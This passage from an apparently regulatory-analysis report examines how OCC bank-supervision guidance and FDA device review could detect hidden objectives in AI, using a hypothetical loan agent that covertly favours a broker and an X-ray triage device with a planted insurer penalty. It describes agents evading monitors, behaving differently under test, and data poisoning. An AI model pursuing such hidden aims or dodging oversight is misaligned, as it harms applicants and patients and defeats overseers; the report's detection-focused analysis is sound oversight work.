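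The framework is a resource for examiners, which gives it a different legal character from a rule and even from SR 26-2. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its wording is accordingly mild, describing what a bank "may" document and how its controls "could" increase. An examiner can use the framework to decide what to ask about the loan agent, but a bank that had never tested the agent would not have breached it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks can still use the framework to learn what examiners may consider.

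The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. It also discloses that AI helped prepare the text and that a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The components on human control and on cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
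| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
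| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

As an overarching principle, the OCC suggests that a bank could apply stronger controls where an agent's failure or misuse would do more harm. The bank would classify each use by its potential consequences, the amount of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the bank lets the system act on its behalf. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

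That is a sensible way to limit damage, but it works less well for hidden objectives. Sophistication matters a great deal for them, because only a fairly capable system can find another way to help the broker when the bank blocks the first. The loan agent might also look safer than it is, because it cannot lend money by itself, a loan officer approves every recommendation, and the bank can correct a bad one before it pays out the loan.

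Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could consider, such as reversibility, autonomy, explainability and provenance. Provenance is the most useful here because it leads the bank to ask whose language model the vendor started with and who has trained it since. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The loan officer sees only what the agent chose to put in the file, but if the bank gives heavy weight to the officer's approval, it could place the agent in a lower tier and scrutinize it less.

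### Permitted use and human review

The first component covers what the bank allows the agent to do. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change.

The record might allow the loan agent to read applications, request documents, search one employment database and write recommendations, but forbid it to change loan terms or contact brokers. The agent can favour the broker's clients without breaking any of these limits on its actions, because its approved job includes deciding which questions to ask.

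Limits can still help in two ways. First, the bank could withhold the broker's identity from the agent, which would then have to infer it from other details, such as a standard phrase in the broker's cover notes. Second, an attempt to get around a limit could expose the agent's objective. Suppose the agent repeatedly tried to open the file that matches applications to brokers, which it did not need for its work. The bank's access controls would block and log each attempt, giving an investigator evidence about what the agent was trying to find out. This helps only if somebody reads the log and treats the attempts as more than a technical fault.

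The OCC describes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. The loan officer is in the loop, and would probably catch a recommendation that contradicted the documents in the file. But the agent's favouritism makes the broker's files look better. For example, if the agent never asked a client about a gap in employment, the file contains no awkward explanation. The officer could find the pattern only by comparing many files from different brokers, but the officer's job is to decide one application at a time.

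### Extending model risk management to an agent

In the framework's component on model risk management, the OCC restores part of what footnote 3 removed. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of the established principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring these systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. It can base these changes on the system's potential consequences, how quickly it changes, its reliance on outside suppliers and its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs).

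Non-determinism weakens the best test from the credit-score case, which was to change the broker on an application and score it again. A formula gives the same answer every time, so one pair of applications is enough to reveal a 20-point bonus. Now suppose that the agent recommends approval for a borderline applicant 70% of the time, and 90% of the time if the applicant comes from the favoured broker. If the validator runs each version once and the runs are independent, this is what could happen:

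| Result of one pair of runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both approved | 63% |
| Both refused | 3% |
| Only the favoured broker's client approved | 27% |
| Only the other applicant approved | 7% |

The results match about two times in three, and the validator sees no preference. In 7% of cases, the preference appears reversed. The test still works, but the validator has to repeat it many times and compare the rates. The test also has to cover more than the recommendation, because the agent might treat the two applicants differently in its questions and still reach the same conclusion.

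Other validation steps change more. A validator can list the inputs to a credit score and plot the effect of each one, but an agent reads free text and fetches further data for itself, so there is no fixed list. The supplier may also update the underlying language model, so a validation finished in March could be out of date by June. The OCC recognises this problem when it refers to continuously updated models, and that reference would justify repeating the tests after each update, if the supplier tells the bank about it.

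The component gives the bank a reason to use methods that could expose an unapproved aim, such as comparing the agent with a second system. But Morrison Foerster describes it as a way to adapt familiar work. Under that account, the bank decides whether to search for such an aim, as it does for a credit score under SR 26-2. The bank might also make the work more independent, by bringing in outside specialists for an agent that makes serious decisions, or less independent, by letting the team that bought the agent check it.

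### Performance monitoring

Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adjust its metrics, thresholds and reporting to an AI system's potential consequences and expected variability. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

The broker preference falls between these two. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 applications a month, 200 of them from the broker, and asks the broker's clients an average of two follow-up questions and other applicants three. The overall average is then 2.98, which nobody would investigate. An alarm for rare, serious events would not go off either, because the favours are small and happen 200 times a month.

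However, an agent leaves more evidence than a credit score. Its log can record every question it asked and every record it looked up. If the bank sorts the log by broker, the difference between two questions and three is plain after a few hundred applications. The bank would not have to wait for defaults, as it would with outcomes analysis. It could also compare how often the agent counts overtime as income, or how old a payslip it will accept, from one broker to another.

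This form of monitoring can detect an unapproved aim only if somebody chooses the right comparison. A dashboard of complaints, processing times and error rates would look the same with or without the broker preference. A bank would be much more likely to detect such an aim if it compared a few of the agent's choices across every group that might profit from them, including brokers and its own sales staff. But with so many groups, some would differ by chance.

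### Testing and independent challenge

The OCC puts testing in the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that an agent's controls continue to work. Under the testing component, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on materiality. Both points encourage a bank to focus on the limits placed on the agent. To test a control, the bank might instruct the agent to contact a broker and confirm that the software blocks the message. It might also add some bad recommendations to the loan officers' queue and count how many they reject. Both tests are worthwhile, but the agent would pass the first and play no part in the second, whatever its objectives regarding the broker.

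Materiality has the same weakness here as it did for the credit score, because it depends on what the bank could lose, not on what the broker could gain.

A test for a hidden objective would give the agent a choice between its approved task and another objective it might have. The validator could write pairs of applications that differ only in the broker and leave several doubtful points in each, so that the agent has to use judgement. Any preference for a broker should be easiest to see in these borderline applications, because a very strong or very weak applicant leaves the agent little to decide. The test applications would also need to look real, because an agent that recognised them could treat every broker equally until the test was over. A bank could reduce this risk by mixing invented applications into the live queue, if its lawyers and the companies that supply employment records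 agreed.

Independent challenge and internal audit fall under the same component, and the OCC also suggests in its overarching principle that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation. But validation and audit are different jobs. In SR 26-2, the agencies say internal audit usually judges whether risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, without repeating the validation. An auditor who took that approach to the loan agent would confirm that the bank had classified it, recorded its permitted uses and tested its controls. The bank could have done all of this properly while the agent was still helping the broker.

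A challenger has more freedom and can ask who would profit if the agent were biased, but it is difficult to find someone equipped to pursue the answer. Bank validators are generally experts in statistics and lending, and few banks are likely to employ people who have questioned an agent about its training or judged whether its written reasoning reflects how it decided. The challenger may also be two companies removed from the language model, since the vendor bought it from another company.

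### State examiners

The OCC supervises national banks, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That share is by number of banks, many of them small, not by assets. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use when inspecting AI. *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes this as the start of an effort to define AI oversight inside banks and financial technology companies.

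The playbook matters for the loan case because these examiners visit many of the small banks that a dishonest vendor might prefer. A list of questions would at least establish whether the bank knows it is using an agent, who built it and what it can do. The list would be less useful for detecting a hidden objective that neither the bank nor the vendor knows about. The examiner could learn more by requesting the agent's log with the broker's name beside each application, since the bank may never have combined these records.

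### Regimes that kept these systems inside the rules

*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, calls international approaches to AI risk "increasingly divergent". In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 model risk principles, SS1/23, apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Their definition of a model allows qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so the principles could cover the loan agent because it writes a recommendation. The bank would then have to arrange an independent validation.

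Canada's banking regulator went further by naming AI and machine-learning methods in Guideline E-23's definition of a model. It published the final guideline in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead drafted separate guidelines for AI, including generative AI and agents, and opened them for consultation in November 2025. Under the draft, financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The OCC, by contrast, gives technical sophistication less weight than consequences.

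Bringing the agent within such rules gives somebody outside the development team a duty to examine it, which is an advantage over footnote 3. But a duty to validate and monitor a system does not by itself require a bank to test for deception, goal drift (a gradual change in what an agent pursues), or behaviour that changes when the agent detects that someone is watching. A British validator could compare the agent's recommendations with repayment records, review its documentation and check its performance every quarter, and still miss that it favours the broker's clients.

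### Was it right to leave agents out?

Critics of footnote 3 say that the agencies removed guidance where banks most needed it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because it covers the whole economy and starts from a year when few people used generative AI. The critics' argument does not depend on the figure, though. If the agencies thought that a credit score deserved independent validation, it is odd that they now give banks less guidance on a system that chooses its own questions.

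Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

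The case for the exclusion is that rules for quantitative models would fit agents badly. The loan agent has no fixed list of inputs, its answers vary from one run to the next, and its supplier can change it without the bank's involvement. A bank that validated it using a process designed for credit scores might produce extensive documentation and be falsely reassured. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns about such category errors in risk management. Its example is that in the early 2000s, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, whether it was corporate debt or a slice of a pool of mortgage securities. Calling both a formula and an agent "models" could be a similar mistake.

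The same warning applies to footnote 3, however, because it puts an assistant that tidies up emails in the same excluded class as an agent that helps decide who gets a loan. The OCC's framework is better because it separates the two by their consequences. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, also favours distinguishing between uses, with lighter regulation for low-risk AI.

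Some commentators also think the gap is smaller than it looks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks are still obliged to confront the risks of these systems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, contends that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI operates safely. That is plausible for failures examiners have seen before, such as a vendor going out of business or a system leaking customers' data, but less convincing for a hidden objective, because the tools that would expose one depend on somebody suspecting it first.

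For this fault, the exclusion probably matters less than its critics suggest. Even without the exclusion, SR 26-2 would not have required a bank to look for the agent's preference, and a bank that ignored the guidance would not have faced criticism for that alone. The exclusion does remove the presumption that an independent expert will examine the system before it affects customers. The agencies could restore that presumption without applying every validation step to agents. They could say that someone independent should review any agent that influences lending, and leave the methods open while the technology changes.

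## Reviewing an AI medical device before it is sold

A bank largely decides for itself how hard to examine a model, but a company that wants to sell the chest X-ray triage device has to satisfy the FDA first. Suppose the device is an ordinary image classifier. It gives each scan an urgency score from 0 to 100 and moves any scan that scores 50 or more to the front of the radiologists' queue. Each scan arrives with a header, a block of text that records details such as the patient's age, the scanner's settings and, in this example, the insurer's name. Someone at the manufacturer has planted a rule that subtracts 15 points whenever the header names one insurer, which covers 5% of patients.

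### Is the software a device?

The FDA reviews software only if it is legally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide how to care for a patient. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain medical signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

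The triage device analyses X-rays, so it fails the first criterion and needs FDA review. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug to the doctor could be exempt.

The agency revised its interpretation of the criteria in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made the change without seeking public comment, and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

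A hidden preference is harder to notice when the software recommends only one option. A doctor who sees three possible drugs can ask why the software ranked a cheap one last. If the software shows only one drug, the doctor has to think of the alternatives without help.

General-purpose chatbots also fall outside FDA review, because whether a product is legally a device depends on its intended use, and chatbot makers generally do not sell them for diagnosis or treatment. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, which worries some patient advocates and medical ethicists. A patient who uploads an X-ray to a chatbot gets an answer from a system the FDA has not examined.

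### The opioid alert in Practice Fusion's software

The Practice Fusion case shows what can happen when nobody reviews clinical software for hidden interests. An opioid maker paid for an on-screen alert in the company's record-keeping software for doctors, a type of software that FDA device review generally doesn't cover. According to the Justice Department's documents, the alert drew doctors' attention to a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included opioids. It ran from 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

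Federal prosecutors in Vermont uncovered the scheme by investigating Practice Fusion. They had already brought a case against another vendor of medical records software. In November 2020 the opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

The software was certified under a federal programme for electronic health records. Doctors could receive government incentive payments for using such software only if it was certified. Certification tests whether the software has the required functions, such as displaying alerts, so an alert that appeared at the right moment would pass regardless of who had paid for it. The Justice Department also alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained its certification by concealing that the software did not meet some of the technical requirements, but that allegation was separate from the opioid alert.

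Doctors were the last check. They could judge whether the alert made medical sense for the patient, but they could not see the contract behind it. The fourth criterion for exempt software has the same weakness, because a clinician can review the reasons a program displays for a recommendation without learning why its developers chose those reasons.

### Choosing a route to market

There are three main routes to market for a medical device, and the evidence the FDA demands increases with the risk.

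| Route | Usual devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, called the predicate |
| De Novo request | New types of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the FDA's general rules and any special controls for that type |
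| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with evidence from clinical studies |

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports about 1,600 authorised AI devices. Most were cleared through 510(k), and radiology is the largest field. The triage device would probably take the 510(k) route too. The FDA created a category for radiology triage software in 2018, when it granted a De Novo request for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, so later products have predicates to cite.

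A 510(k) reviewer compares the new device with its predicate. If the predicate catches 88% of collapsed lungs and the new device catches 89%, the comparison favours the new device, and the reviewer could not tell from those two figures that the insurer was involved. If the predicate had the same planted rule, the two devices would look even more alike.

The FDA writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance on AI devices, that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI. The two must have the same intended use, and the AI device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A reviewer could argue that a device built on a foundation model raises a different question, because an older program could not have an objective of its own. If the FDA agreed, the maker would need another route, probably De Novo, and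 the agency could write a special control for the problem.

So far, the FDA's special controls deal with more familiar faults than hidden objectives. For software that analyses pictures from swallowed capsule cameras, they address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

The maker's internal records might reveal more than the comparison. Federal quality rules require manufacturers to document, review and approve design changes, so the records may contain evidence of the planted rule, such as a request from someone in sales. The FDA normally inspects the manufacturer before granting premarket approval, but it generally does not assess compliance with these rules when it reviews a 510(k).

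A company that files a 510(k) must also state that the submission is truthful and omits no material fact. A manufacturer that lies in this statement can be prosecuted if someone later finds the rule it hid in the device.

### Describing the device and the model

The FDA issued the draft guidance in January 2025, and it appears still to be a draft in early December 2026. The agency put the final version in the second tier of *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, then moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The final version will contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. In January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*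 (2026), so manufacturers now have less settled advice about evidence than they had a year earlier.

In the device description, the manufacturer tells the FDA that the product uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, who will use it and how it fits into the hospital's work. Under the draft, the manufacturer should also say whether people or machines enter the inputs. For the triage device, the hospital's imaging system would send each scan automatically. The description might list the input as a chest X-ray in the standard file format, which is true but omits that the program reads the insurer's name in the header. A reviewer who asked for every header field the software uses would get either a more useful answer or a false one that could later be evidence of fraud.

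Hospitals can also adjust some devices, such as by changing the score at which a scan counts as urgent. The FDA wants to know about every such setting, who can change it, and whether it applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. A threshold that the hospital could vary from patient to patient would be worth asking about, because someone could use it after the review to disadvantage a particular insurer's patients.

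A separate model description covers the model's architecture, the features it uses and how the developers chose them, and the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The manufacturer also explains how the software processes the data before the model receives them and how it adjusts the score afterwards. An honest description of the adjustment would reveal the planted rule, because the software subtracts the 15 points at that stage.

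The FDA's draft guidance asks for a description detailed enough to "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model", but it does not tell reviewers to build that model. Building it could be a strong test. If an independent team rebuilt the classifier from the description and ran both versions on the same scans, including the headers, the original would score one insurer's patients 15 points lower and the copy would not. The team would also need the training data and a good deal of time.

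### Training data and test data

In the draft, the FDA warns that data can hide a model's mistakes. Its example is a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas appear next to a ruler. A model trained on them may learn to recognise rulers. If the test photographs have rulers too, the model will seem accurate, and the mistake will be particularly hard to find. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the developers, and says these data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. It suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

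Testing at different sites helps reveal an association with insurance that the model learned by accident. Suppose the insurer's patients at the training hospitals mostly went to outpatient clinics, where collapsed lungs are rare and the scanners produce images with a distinctive texture. The model might learn to treat that texture as a sign of low urgency. At another hospital, where the emergency department uses the same type of scanner, the model would miss emergencies and its accuracy would fall.

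The planted rule is harder to find because it depends on the insurer's name rather than the hospital. Many American insurers operate in only one state or region. If the three test sites are elsewhere, the test data may include no patients affected by the rule. Even a test site in the insurer's territory might not help, because hospitals usually remove identifying details from scans before releasing them for research. If they also remove the insurer's name, the rule never operates during the test, and the device performs exactly as it would without the rule.

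The FDA's draft says that manufacturers should process test data only in ways that represent what the model will encounter in real use, and a careful reviewer could rely on that sentence. Scans without insurers' names are not representative if hospitals will send those names. The reviewer could ask the manufacturer to replace the missing headers on the test scans with invented but realistic ones. It would then take little effort to submit the same scans twice, with a different insurer each time, much as a bank validator could swap the broker's code. One pair of runs would show the 15-point difference if it included the right insurer.

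### Performance and subgroup results

Performance validation compares the finished device's results with a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. For collapsed lungs, the standard might be the agreed opinion of several radiologists who have not seen the device's scores. The manufacturer reports measures such as sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that the device flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag.

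Suppose the headers are intact and the test includes 200 patients with collapsed lungs, 10 of whom have the targeted insurer. The device flags 90% of the other 190 patients but only 70% of those 10. It flags 178 of the 200 in total, a sensitivity of 89% instead of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 93%, so the reviewer would not notice a drop of one percentage point. Specificity would rise slightly, because the rule also prevents some false alarms.

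These figures hold only if the rule pushes some scans below the threshold. A subtler rule could keep every flag but move the insurer's patients to the back of the urgent group. Sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, and reviewers could detect the effect only by measuring how long each patient waited.

Subgroup analysis could expose the preference if the manufacturer chose the right subgroups. The FDA generally considers it appropriate to break results down by site, equipment and patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, but its examples don't include insurance. If the insurer mainly covered older people, a gap might appear between age groups, but the manufacturer could attribute it to age itself.

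Even a table of results by insurer could be inconclusive. The device caught seven of the 10 targeted patients. If its true detection rate for that insurer were 90%, it would catch seven or fewer out of 10 about 7% of the time by chance, and a table with a dozen insurers would probably contain at least one result like this. The manufacturer could settle the question by running the same scans through the device under different insurers' names, but the draft's advice on subgroups does not include this test.

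### Listing a hidden objective as a hazard

Risk assessment is one of the two parts of the review that come closest to a search for hidden objectives. The FDA expects a risk management file and refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, and to AAMI CR34971, which adapts that standard to AI. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, and reduces unacceptable risks. Under an older FDA rule quoted in the draft, manufacturers should look for hazards in "both normal and fault conditions", which is broad enough to cover a device that works exactly as a dishonest programmer intended.

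An entry for the triage device could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The urgency score depends on something unrelated to the patient's condition |
| Route to harm | An urgent scan waits in the ordinary queue while the patient's lung collapses further |
| Severity | Possible death |
| Probability | Unknown |
| Control | Remove every header field that the model does not need |
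| Check on the control | Submit the same scans under different insurers' names and compare the scores |

Once somebody has written the first line, the process leads from a vague worry to a design change and then to a test that would find the planted rule. Removing the header fields would leave only the weak traces of insurance type that Chen and colleagues found in the images themselves.

The probability is hard to estimate because no failure rate exists for hidden objectives. When device manufacturers decide how much care a program needs, IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, already has them assume that the software will fail, so the severity of the possible harm matters most. They could treat a hidden objective the same way.

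The larger difficulty is that the manufacturer writes the file, and a company that planted the rule will not list it. An honest company could list such a rule as a possible risk, especially if it had bought its model from someone else, but its engineers would have to consider that a model might serve another party's interests. The draft's advice on AI risks mostly concerns a different problem, which is users who misunderstand the device or lack information about it. FDA reviewers can request further information, so they could reasonably ask any manufacturer, even one nobody suspected, how it had ruled out the influence of non-clinical data.

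### Cybersecurity review

The cybersecurity part of the review also comes close, because the FDA already expects manufacturers to consider deliberate attackers. The agency's draft guidance names threats that can specifically affect AI devices. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists model theft, data poisoning (inserting false or altered data) and model inversion (inferring details of the model or its data).

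Data poisoning could produce the insurer preference without anyone planting code. An attacker with access to the training data could relabel a few hundred urgent scans from the insurer's patients as routine, and the model would learn the association. Researchers have poisoned medical language models in experiments, so this is a practical concern. The FDA asks how a manufacturer stores and secures its data and tracks its versions. Good version records could show that someone changed those labels, and when.

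These protections are meant for a company guarding its model against someone else. An employee with permission to edit the labels is not an intruder, and a company that wants the preference will not report its own edit as an attack. If the preference arose in training without anyone intending it, there is no attacker to find. Cybersecurity reviewers look for attacks on the model and do not consider whether the model itself might be an adversary.

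Security engineers give a component they don't trust only the data it needs, block its access to everything else and record what it does. For the triage device, this would mean sending the model the picture without the header and logging its scores. This would cost little, and it would stop the header rule whether an outsider, an employee or the company that supplied the model had planted it. The approach would be less effective for a device that needs a patient's full medical history, because the insurer's name may appear in many places in that history.

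### The evidence behind devices already on the market

Public records suggest that many AI devices reached the market with less evidence than the draft recommends. Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2025. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for 218 (24%). The rest did not make clear whether there had been one.

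Of the 505 devices with a study, 193 had a retrospective one, which uses existing records or scans. Only 41 had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, and 12 (2.4%) had a randomised trial. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a guide for device companies, cites the 2.4% figure as part of an "evidence gap". Results were available by sex for 29% of the 505 devices and by age group for 23%.

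FDA staff see more than the public summaries contain, so the agency may have had subgroup results that were never published. Most of these devices also predate the 2025 draft. And a retrospective study isn't necessarily poor evidence for a program that reads X-rays, because an old scan of a collapsed lung tests the software about as well as a new one. But the study design matters for detecting the insurer preference, because a retrospective study usually relies on stored scans, often without their original headers, whereas a prospective study in a working hospital would include the insurers' names and the actual waiting times. If manufacturers seldom publish results by age, very few are likely to publish them by insurer.

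### Generative AI devices

The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device, as a spokesperson for its parent department confirmed to MedTech Dive after August 2026. By that month, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI. Two generative products that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report have received its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the FDA's work with a manufacturer but doesn't permit sale. A pilot programme called TEMPO also lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation.

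A device that drafts reports could disadvantage patients covered by a particular insurer in more ways than a device that only produces a score. It might report a collapsed lung on one patient's scan and a possible small collapse that the doctor should check on another's. Both reports could be defensible, but the second patient would probably wait longer.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting to generative AI in November 2024. The committee advises the agency but cannot make rules. Members wanted manufacturers to disclose more about the underlying model and its training data, and to tell users when a device relies on generative AI. They also stressed monitoring after sale, because the same device may perform differently at different hospitals.

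In November 2025 the committee considered generative AI for mental health treatment. Members saw a chance to help people who can't get a therapist, but wanted good clinical evidence, human oversight and a plan for users at risk of suicide. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The committee's advice at both meetings mostly concerned errors, evidence and supervision. Members also wanted developers to disclose training data, which could help someone trace a hidden objective, but they wanted it for other reasons.

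The FDA set out its own ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA acknowledges the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. The agency suggests assessing a device's competence instead, roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of assessment, standard benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions.

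A benchmark would probably miss the insurer preference for the same reasons an ordinary accuracy test would. A more promising option for the second stage is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working hospital but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. Because it would receive real scans with real headers, as in ordinary use, it would be unlikely to behave differently from normal. If radiologists graded the draft reports without seeing the insurer's name, and the hospital then compared the grades by insurer, it could find a consistent difference before any patient had to wait longer as a result.

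The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to in their own submissions. This would help fill gaps in a manufacturer's knowledge of a model it has bought, but the developer can disclose only what it knows.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the proposed tests are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz also criticises the FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. That criticism applies to the triage device. As with the bank's statement of purpose, a requirement that urgency must not depend on the insurer would make any effect of the insurer on urgency a failure, and the manufacturer would have to test for it.

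In the same paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has raised this idea before and been reluctant to act on it. The exchange could be worthwhile for detecting the insurer preference, because hospitals have the insurers' names and waiting times that premarket tests usually lack. But patients would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, and someone would have to compare the waiting times by insurer.

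## Approving changes in advance and re-checking updated models

Any update that changes a model's weights can also change whom the model favours. Retraining on new scans could teach the X-ray device to rank one insurer's patients as less urgent, even if the version the FDA authorised treated everyone alike. The loan agent is at greater risk because another company can replace the language model behind it. Even a perfect review of version 1 would not find a preference that first appears in version 2.

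### What the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. One exception is a change listed in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, the FDA reviews them together, and the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission. Congress explicitly authorised these plans in 2022. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has since finalised principles for other countries' versions.

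The FDA issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and published the current version (2025) in August 2025. The current version has the same three parts as the 2024 one, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The last column shows what a manufacturer might write for the X-ray device.

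| Part | Contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it may happen, whether it is automatic, and whether it applies to every hospital | Retrain once a year on new scans to raise sensitivity, for all hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Sensitivity of at least 90% on scans the developers have not seen |
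| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, including unintended bias | More collapsed lungs found early, with a risk of more false alarms |

In the 2024 text, the FDA describes three kinds of change that may qualify. A manufacturer can improve the device's measured performance, usually by retraining. It can enable the device to accept new inputs, such as the patient's age or scans from another make of machine. It can adapt the device to a particular group of patients within the population for which the FDA already authorised it. Each change must keep the device within its intended use and should be specific enough to test.

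One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the X-ray device. The software reads chest X-rays and moves a scan up the queue if a feeding tube may be in the wrong place. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes and make it work with more X-ray machines. Teaching it to find collapsed lungs would require a new submission, even if it found them just as accurately, because the plan does not list that change.

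The FDA therefore judges a procedure for producing and testing future updates, and the impact assessment is the manufacturer's forecast about models that have not been trained yet.

### What happens after the test

If an update does not meet its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Releasing the failed update would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

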